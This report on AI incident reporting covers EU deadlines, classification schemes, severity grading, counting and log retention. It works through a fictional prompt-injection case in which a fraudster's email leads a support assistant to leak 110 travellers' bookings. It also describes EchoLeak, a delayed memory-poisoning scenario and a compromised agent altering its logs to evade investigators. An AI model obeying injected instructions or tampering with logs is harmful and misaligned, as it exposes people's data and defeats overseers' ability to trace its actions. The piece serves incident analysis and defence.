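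Those are good reasons for leaving the final decision to courts, but not for waiting until then to tell anyone. In the lending example, if the whole gap in approval rates were unlawful, the lender would wrongly refuse 200 people in group B for every 1,000 who applied. With 1,000 such applicants a month, there would be 7,200 more wrong refusals during a three-year court case. Few of those people would sue, because few would know they had been wrongly refused. Under the draft guidance, incident reports are similarly meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns.

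The Dutch courts also had many opportunities to stop the authority but for years did not. The country's highest administrative court allowed the authority to reclaim whole allowances until October 2019. Judges saw one family's missing paperwork at a time, so they were poorly placed to notice that the authority was treating thousands of families the same way.

An incident report should therefore describe a suspected infringement and the facts behind it, without declaring that the company broke the law. Regulators would also need to avoid treating the report as a confession, or companies would stop calculating approval rates by group.

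### Deciding within 15 days

No one can authoritatively determine within 15 days whether a right was infringed. Article 73 partly addresses this by requiring a report even when the causal link is only likely, but it doesn't specify how sure the provider must be that there was an infringement at all.

The deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. On a literal reading, a provider could claim that it became aware only when a court ruled against it, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning. If instead any complaint of unfairness counted as awareness, the rule would produce the excessive reporting that the Commission wants to avoid.

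Equality law suggests a usable middle position. The provider should report when it knows facts from which a court could presume an infringement, even if it expects to rebut the presumption. A ratio of 0.6 among 2,000 applicants would normally be enough if it persists when similar applicants are compared. So would a single instruction to treat foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. The wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board would not be enough because, as Hennis notes, no published account points to a breach of an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights.

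The provider's lawyers can make that preliminary judgement in 15 days if technical staff give them the selection rates, the model's inputs and a sample of decisions. Palmen's memo shows that someone inside an organisation can recognise a wrong years before a public inquiry does. It also shows why the person who makes the assessment needs to be able to report directly to the regulator, and not only to their superiors. The equality body or data-protection authority can then examine the justification, and a court can settle the matter if the company disputes the result.

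Providers have only two days to report a "widespread infringement", which may include the same unlawful practice harming people in at least three member states at once. Recruitment software that employers across Europe use could easily cause one. Two days is enough to send the approval rates and say which countries use the product, but not to work out why the rates differ.

A deadline that starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident also gives the provider a reason not to look for one. The Act's deadlines will do little about patterns of unequal outcomes unless providers also have to compare outcomes between groups at fixed intervals, such as every three months. The 15 days could then start on the date each comparison is due, whether or not the provider has done it.

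## How to classify and grade an incident, and what records that takes

One event can combine several of the failures described so far. Suppose the vendor adds a tool that lets its support assistant look up orders and bookings. The model fills in the client's name, and the tool runs under an account that can read every client's records. A fraudster posing as a customer emails Harrow's support address, saying that a system check is under way and that the assistant must list every Pellgate booking for August. The assistant calls the tool with "Pellgate" as the client and sends him 40 bookings with the names, home addresses and travel dates of 110 people. Three weeks later, a traveller complains to Pellgate that someone who knew her flight times phoned her, claimed to work for Pellgate and charged her £600 for baggage.

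The vendor could file this incident as a prompt injection, a misuse of a tool, a leak between customers or a fraud. All four labels are accurate, but if the vendor has to choose one, it will undercount the other three. The choice may also affect the repair, because an engineer who receives a report headed "prompt injection" will probably work on filters for incoming email and may leave the lookup tool's account unchanged.

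Such overlaps are common. Kumar and colleagues tagged the records in their registry with ten mechanisms from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software-security risks. Of the 451 records to which the list applied, 350 had more than one tag. Some of that overlap arises because the list's own categories overlap, but a scheme with one label per record would have hidden all of it.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models each labelled 6,639 records, giving each record exactly one of 20 categories or marking it out of scope. The study then mapped the pairs of categories on which the models disagreed. Single labels don't show whether a disagreement arose because one model misread the record or because the record belonged in both categories. Almost 95% of the records came from catalogues of software flaws, so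 many may describe weaknesses that nobody ever exploited.

### Sorting by cause, harm or technique

Researchers have built several schemes for classifying AI incidents, and each sorts by something different. Sidhu and colleagues and Krawczyk and colleagues describe the main ones. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) and a causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sort by cause. CSET's framework and a second MIT taxonomy, of risk domains, sort by harm. ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. This is roughly how they would describe the stolen bookings:

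| Scheme | What it records | The stolen bookings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | Customer support; a language model; failure to separate instructions from data | Who suffered, and how badly |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether on purpose, and before or after release | A person, on purpose, after release | The technical fault |
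| CSET harm framework | The kind of harm, whether it is tangible, and whether it has happened yet | Financial loss for one traveller; loss of privacy for the others | How it happened |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven domains and 24 subdomains | Privacy and security, or malicious use | The order of events |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's tactics and techniques | Prompt injection, then theft of data | The harm |
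| CoSAI's response framework | The attack route and the area affected | A deployment incident and a data incident | The account with too much access |

The MIT causal taxonomy is awkward to apply here because two classifications are defensible. "A person, on purpose" fits because the fraudster acted deliberately, while "the AI system, by accident" fits because the system looked up the bookings and sent them, which nobody at the vendor intended. ATLAS describes attacks, so it doesn't cover the pressure-cooker burn, which involved no attacker.

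Even one document can contain two classification schemes. The main text of CoSAI's framework has five domains: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Its executive summary has four groups: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias, and misuse. Data poisoning is a data incident in the main text but a security vulnerability in the summary, so two teams following the same framework could produce figures that don't match.

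Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is less of a problem than having several legal definitions. Legal definitions determine people's obligations, so somebody eventually has to reconcile them, while taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. That seems right, and it is a good reason to record cause, harm and technique separately instead of looking for one perfect taxonomy.

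In practice the extra fields often stay empty. The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of the database's reports contain only basic facts such as the date, the deployer and a description. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither this database nor the AIAAIC Repository had a standard field for severity, cause or software version.

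### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry that Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026 is the most careful attempt so far to require such fields for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026.

Each record needs at least one source that the curators could retrieve, with a word-for-word quotation documenting the event or the flaw. The curators excluded another 52 leads for lack of such a source. A quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

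The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. The registry excludes deepfakes, bias audits, most text-only jailbreaks and older types of classifier that rank people or decide their eligibility. It would therefore exclude the Dutch childcare-benefits model, and it can't support any conclusion about automated discrimination.

The fields cover the part of the system involved, the autonomy the agent showed, what triggered the event, the safeguards, and whether a real party suffered a consequence. If the source doesn't include a detail, the curators enter "unknown". A separate field records the AI system's role. In 380 records the agent acted, in 69 it was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a researcher only elicited a response.

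The share of records involving real harm varies with these distinctions. It was 33% when an agent acted, but 86% when a person acted on the output. Among generative systems that acted themselves, it was 24% (81 of 336 records). Excluding records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises that 24% to 40%, so the figure depends heavily on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains.

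With separate fields, researchers can also check what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases. Every case relies on text planted by an attacker, and the cases cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. A developer that relied only on this benchmark would not test for failures like the Replit deletion, which had no attacker.

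None of the registry's 487 records shows what access the agent had to its tools, and the sources for 390 of them don't show how safeguards performed. Information on reversibility was too sparse to analyse. These are among the facts needed to grade an incident, and outsiders can rarely get them, so the operator has to record them.

### How far coders agree

The registry has no figure for agreement between coders. One curator made or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so the check can't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels. The curators marked 113 records as debatable on the AI system's role. Depending on how those are resolved, the share of agent-acted records with real harm could range from 27% to 42%.

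Other studies have measured how well coders agree, with mixed results. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders separately labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and which cases were worst.

Engineers classified incidents much more consistently in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which sorted 156 failures of AI services into four root causes. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If coders agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, coders who agree on 90% of cases when chance alone would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.8. The engineers reached 0.89 on a sample of 31 incidents, although with so few cases the true value could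 plausibly be as low as 0.75.

It helped that they had tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and rewritten the rules, and that they were choosing among only four causes in systems they knew. Public accounts usually make it clear who was hurt but seldom explain what went wrong inside the system, so a coder working from them should be able to mark a cause as uncertain. GMF allows this by having coders mark each label as "known" or "potential".

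### One record for the stolen bookings

A usable record needs separate fields for cause, the part affected, the interest harmed, the stage reached, severity and legal duties. The vendor's record of the stolen bookings might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fraudster's prompt injection | Known |
| Contributing cause | The lookup tool accepted any client's name, and its account could read every client's records | Known |
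| Part affected | User input, tool call and output; no change to the model, the operating rules or the stored bookings | Known |
| Interest harmed | The privacy of 110 travellers; Pellgate's confidential customer list; one traveller's £600 | Known for the leak; probable for the £600 |
| Stage reached | Harm done; the compromise began when the assistant requested the lookup | Probable |
| Severity | Four separate grades, discussed below | Disputed |
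| Legal duties | The vendor must tell Pellgate, which probably has to notify the data-protection authority; a NIS2 report if the vendor is covered and the incident is significant; probably nothing under Article 73 | For lawyers to confirm |
| Repair | The vendor has restricted the account to one client per request; tests not finished | Known |

The £600 is only probable because the caller might have got the flight times elsewhere. The confidence column lets the vendor open the record on the day of the complaint and correct it later. Sidhu and colleagues propose something similar in their incident report template, where reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and state whether the report is initial, follow-up or final.

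Staff should record the facts of an incident first, then record the legal duties separately. If Parliament or a court changes the law, the vendor can work out its duties again from the recorded facts. If staff had recorded only "reportable breach", they would have to reopen the investigation to find out why the incident was reportable.

A repair that a company has announced is also worth separating from one it has tested. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three incident collections. More than three-quarters of the entries included at least one response that did not fit an earlier MIT list of mitigations, such as a lawsuit, a restriction or a denial. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise. The vendor's entry therefore lists its tests as unfinished.

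### Grading severity

Four things matter most to how serious an incident is: its scale, whether anyone can reverse it, how much the AI system did without a person, and how sensitive the data or task was. A simple scheme could grade each from 1 to 4:

| Grade | Scale | Reversibility | Autonomy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person | Undone at almost no cost | A person decides and acts | Public information, trivial tasks |
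| 2 | 2 to 99 people | Undone with some effort | The system acts after a person approves | Contact details, routine business |
| 3 | 100 to 9,999 people | Partly undone | The system acts unless a person stops it | Data or tasks that expose people to crime or serious loss |
| 4 | 10,000 people or more | Permanent | The system acts with no person involved | Health records, physical safety |

The autonomy column follows four levels that the OECD uses, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. The other thresholds are illustrative, and an operator could reasonably choose different ones.

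Suppose a security engineer and a privacy officer both grade the stolen bookings. The engineer counts 40 bookings and gives 2 for scale. He gives 1 for reversibility because nobody altered or deleted a record, so there is nothing to restore. Staff could have seen the lookup on a screen and stopped it, so he gives 3 for autonomy. He gives 2 for sensitivity because names and addresses are contact details. His grades total 8.

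The privacy officer counts the 110 people on those bookings and scores that 3. Nobody can make an address secret again once a fraudster has it, so she scores reversibility 4. No one was looking at the screen that evening, so she scores autonomy 4. The travel dates reveal when each house will be empty, so she scores sensitivity 3. Her total is 14. If the company sends every incident scoring above 11 to its directors, they will hear about this one only if she grades it.

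Neither grader has made a mistake. They differ most over reversibility because the engineer considered whether someone can restore the data, while the privacy officer considered whether anyone can take back the consequences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats the first as a technical question and the second as a separate, practical one.

A rulebook can remove most of the gap by requiring graders to count people instead of bookings, judge reversibility by its practical consequences, and grade the supervision that actually took place. Kumar and colleagues follow the last rule, coding the authority an agent exercised during the event instead of the maximum its maker advertises. Under these rules the engineer would reach at least 13. If he and the privacy officer still disagree about sensitivity, the record should show both grades and the reasons for them.

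The grades should stay separate, because adding them together can rank a death below a leak. Suppose a doctor follows an AI system's wrong advice about a dose and one patient dies. Scale is 1, and so is autonomy, because the doctor made the decision. Reversibility and sensitivity are both 4. The total is 10, four points less than the privacy officer's total for the leak, but no sensible company would treat the death as less serious. Any incident that causes death or serious injury should automatically get the highest severity level.

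Autonomy may work best as a grade for urgency rather than severity. The harm already done to the travellers would be the same if someone had approved the lookup. But an agent that acts unsupervised can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, so autonomy is a good guide to how urgently the operator should intervene.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the agent's individual actions instead of the whole event. An action's grade depends on whether the previous state can be restored, whether the effect reaches anyone besides the user, and whether the action gives someone lasting access. The top level is for chains of at least two completed actions that get steadily worse, such as stealing data and then deleting it. Software can do much of this grading, which should make it more consistent. But graders could still disagree about the stolen bookings, depending on whether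 they count the lookup as a consequential action or only as a step towards sending the email.

### One flaw in 1,000 deployments

Suppose the vendor had sold its lookup tool to 1,000 companies, each running its own copy with the same flaw. Logs show that fraudsters used the flaw at 30 companies and that 920 were untouched. The other 50 kept no logs. The incident count could be 1, 30, 80 or 1,000.

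The figure of 1,000 is the easiest to reject because it counts companies that had a vulnerability, including 920 that suffered no harm. The figure published for Asana's connector bug may have the same weakness.

Choosing between 1 and 30 is harder. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a campaign gets one record however many victims it has. This stops a single flaw from dominating the statistics and suits researchers who want to know how agents fail. It also gives a campaign with 30 victims the same weight as an attack on one company, and Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to assume that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected. The AI Incident Database also groups reports by incident, and by March 2026 it had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. It files similar events involving the same system as "variants".

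It seems better for an official register to count one incident per compromised organisation, because each has its own customers to warn and its own legal duties. A shared campaign number would link the 30 records to each other and to a single record of the flaw. The register could then report one flaw, one campaign, 30 confirmed incidents and 50 unresolved cases. The rate of compromise would be between 3% and 8% of deployments, depending on what happened at the companies without logs. Readers could use the register to check what a number quoted in a newspaper meant.

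The original theft from Pellgate counts as one incident even though it combines an injection, a misused tool and a leak. Analysts can count it under all three categories, as long as they explain that the category counts add up to more than the total number of incidents.

Repeated failures also need a rule. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem and note that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. It could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The vendor may fix the lookup tool in September while the fraudster goes on phoning travellers until Christmas, so the record needs both dates. Any further use of the flaw before the fix can go in the same record, but if he succeeds after the fix, that should be a new incident linked to the old one, because it is evidence that the repair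 failed.

### The records an investigator needs

Almost every entry in the vendor's record depends on a log that someone had to set up before the fraudster wrote. Pustozerova and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues both list what operators should keep for agents. The lists overlap heavily, and the essentials are these:

| Record | What to keep | What it would show about the stolen bookings |
|---|---|---|
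| Inputs | The system prompt, the email and anything else the model received | The fraudster's exact instructions |
| Retrieved data | The source, owner and version of each item | That the bookings belonged to Pellgate |
| Memory changes | Every read and write | Whether the assistant saved the instructions and might follow them again |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments and its response | That the model entered "Pellgate" as the client |
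| Identities | Who started the task, who passed it on, and which account each tool used | That the account could read every client's records |
| Versions | The model, prompt, tools and settings in use, with a history of changes | When the flaw appeared, and so which earlier requests to check |
| Outputs | The exact reply and where it went | Which people's details reached the fraudster |

The vendor can't recover the missing pieces by running the request again. CoSAI notes that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice for the same input, so the original output has to be preserved.

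Both lists also include the model's written reasoning, which could show whether the assistant treated the story about a system check as true or never took into account who was asking. Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the tool calls. A vendor that rents its model may not receive the full reasoning.

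Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds, and each requires different evidence. System factors, such as training or the code around the model, are in place before the conversation begins. Contextual factors, such as a hostile email or a tool with too much access, belong to the particular task. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. All three contributed to the stolen bookings, and fixing only one would leave the vendor exposed.

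EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of classifying an incident from public information. Outsiders could work out that the software around the model had failed to filter a hostile email. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's wishes, or had recognised that they didn't come from the user and obeyed anyway. A repair for one of these faults might not fix the other.

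Pustozerova and colleagues' list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, so that investigators can trace who had which permissions. But a log full of working tokens would be an attractive target for thieves. An operator can instead record an identifier for each token, which is enough to trace the permissions but can't be used to log in.

### How long to keep them

The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months covers only high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't apply to the fictional vendor's assistant. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even where the requirement applies, the Act doesn't specify that logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. A provider could therefore keep a log for the full six months and still be unable to tell which account an agent had used.

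Commercial retention periods can be much shorter. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If the vendor deleted its logs after 30 days and a complaint arrived after three weeks, the vendor would have nine days left to find the fraudster's email.

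Six months can also be too short. Suppose the fraudster's email in January had only made the assistant save a note, "send August bookings to this address when asked", and he had then waited until late July to ask. By then the log of the note's creation could be gone, and the investigator would find a strange instruction in the assistant's memory with no record of where it came from.

A sensible rule is to keep each log for as long as the thing it describes can still cause harm, and for some months afterwards. Operators would keep the record of a memory entry for as long as the entry exists, and a model's version history for as long as anyone uses those versions. They could delete logs of ordinary conversations much sooner. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that operators extend when they need to investigate, with longer periods for riskier work such as financial advice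 or online purchases.

### What monitors miss

Good logs are of little use if nobody knows there is an incident to look for. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it studied. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected and 6.6% of those that people reported.

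The study suggests that the monitors missed so much partly because those in generative AI services were less varied. It counted about 26 different monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents in these services, compared with 74 in other cloud services. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. Coverage may therefore improve as the services mature.

The 38.3% comes from production incidents in cloud services, so it is not an estimate for stolen bookings or dangerous advice. Monitors may well be worse at detecting those, because a service can give harmful advice while appearing to run normally. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

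An operator therefore needs an easy way for outsiders to complain and a way to match each complaint to the right log. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users include a conversation's ID with their feedback, so its staff can go straight to the records. This wouldn't have helped the traveller who lost £600, because she had never used the assistant. Pellgate would have to pass her complaint to the vendor, which would have to search its tool calls for her booking.

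### Privacy, trade secrets and altered logs

The logs that would explain the stolen bookings contain the same names, addresses and travel dates that the fraudster wanted. Keeping them longer means another thief could steal more, and the GDPR requires organisations to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers still recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

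It helps to separate what an operator keeps from what it reports. The vendor could store full logs under tight access, give a regulator the relevant extracts, and publish only the categories in its incident record. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend avoiding narrative in standard reports and making each category broad enough to contain many incidents, so that a rare combination of categories doesn't identify a company. But a record that lists only "Prompt injection, tool misuse, 110 people" leaves out that a single account could read every client's records, which is the detail another vendor would most like to know. A short technical warning could describe that flaw without naming the victims.

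Trade secrets create similar tensions. System prompts, the code around a model and the model's reasoning can all be commercially valuable, and a vendor will hesitate to hand them to a regulator that might disclose them. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access when an incident is serious enough, including visits to the developer's premises. This protects secrets, but the public then has to rely on a few people's account of what happened.

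Logs can be false, too. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may change them to hide what it did, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that leaves nothing to report. One defence is to chain the entries together. The software computes a hash of each new entry combined with the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ + *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone later edits the entry for the Pellgate lookup, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the intruder can't reach.

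Like the hash of a poisoned model, the chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. The code that runs the tools, rather than the agent, should therefore write the log from an account the agent can't use. The booking database and the email server also keep their own logs, which may show a theft that is missing from the assistant's log.
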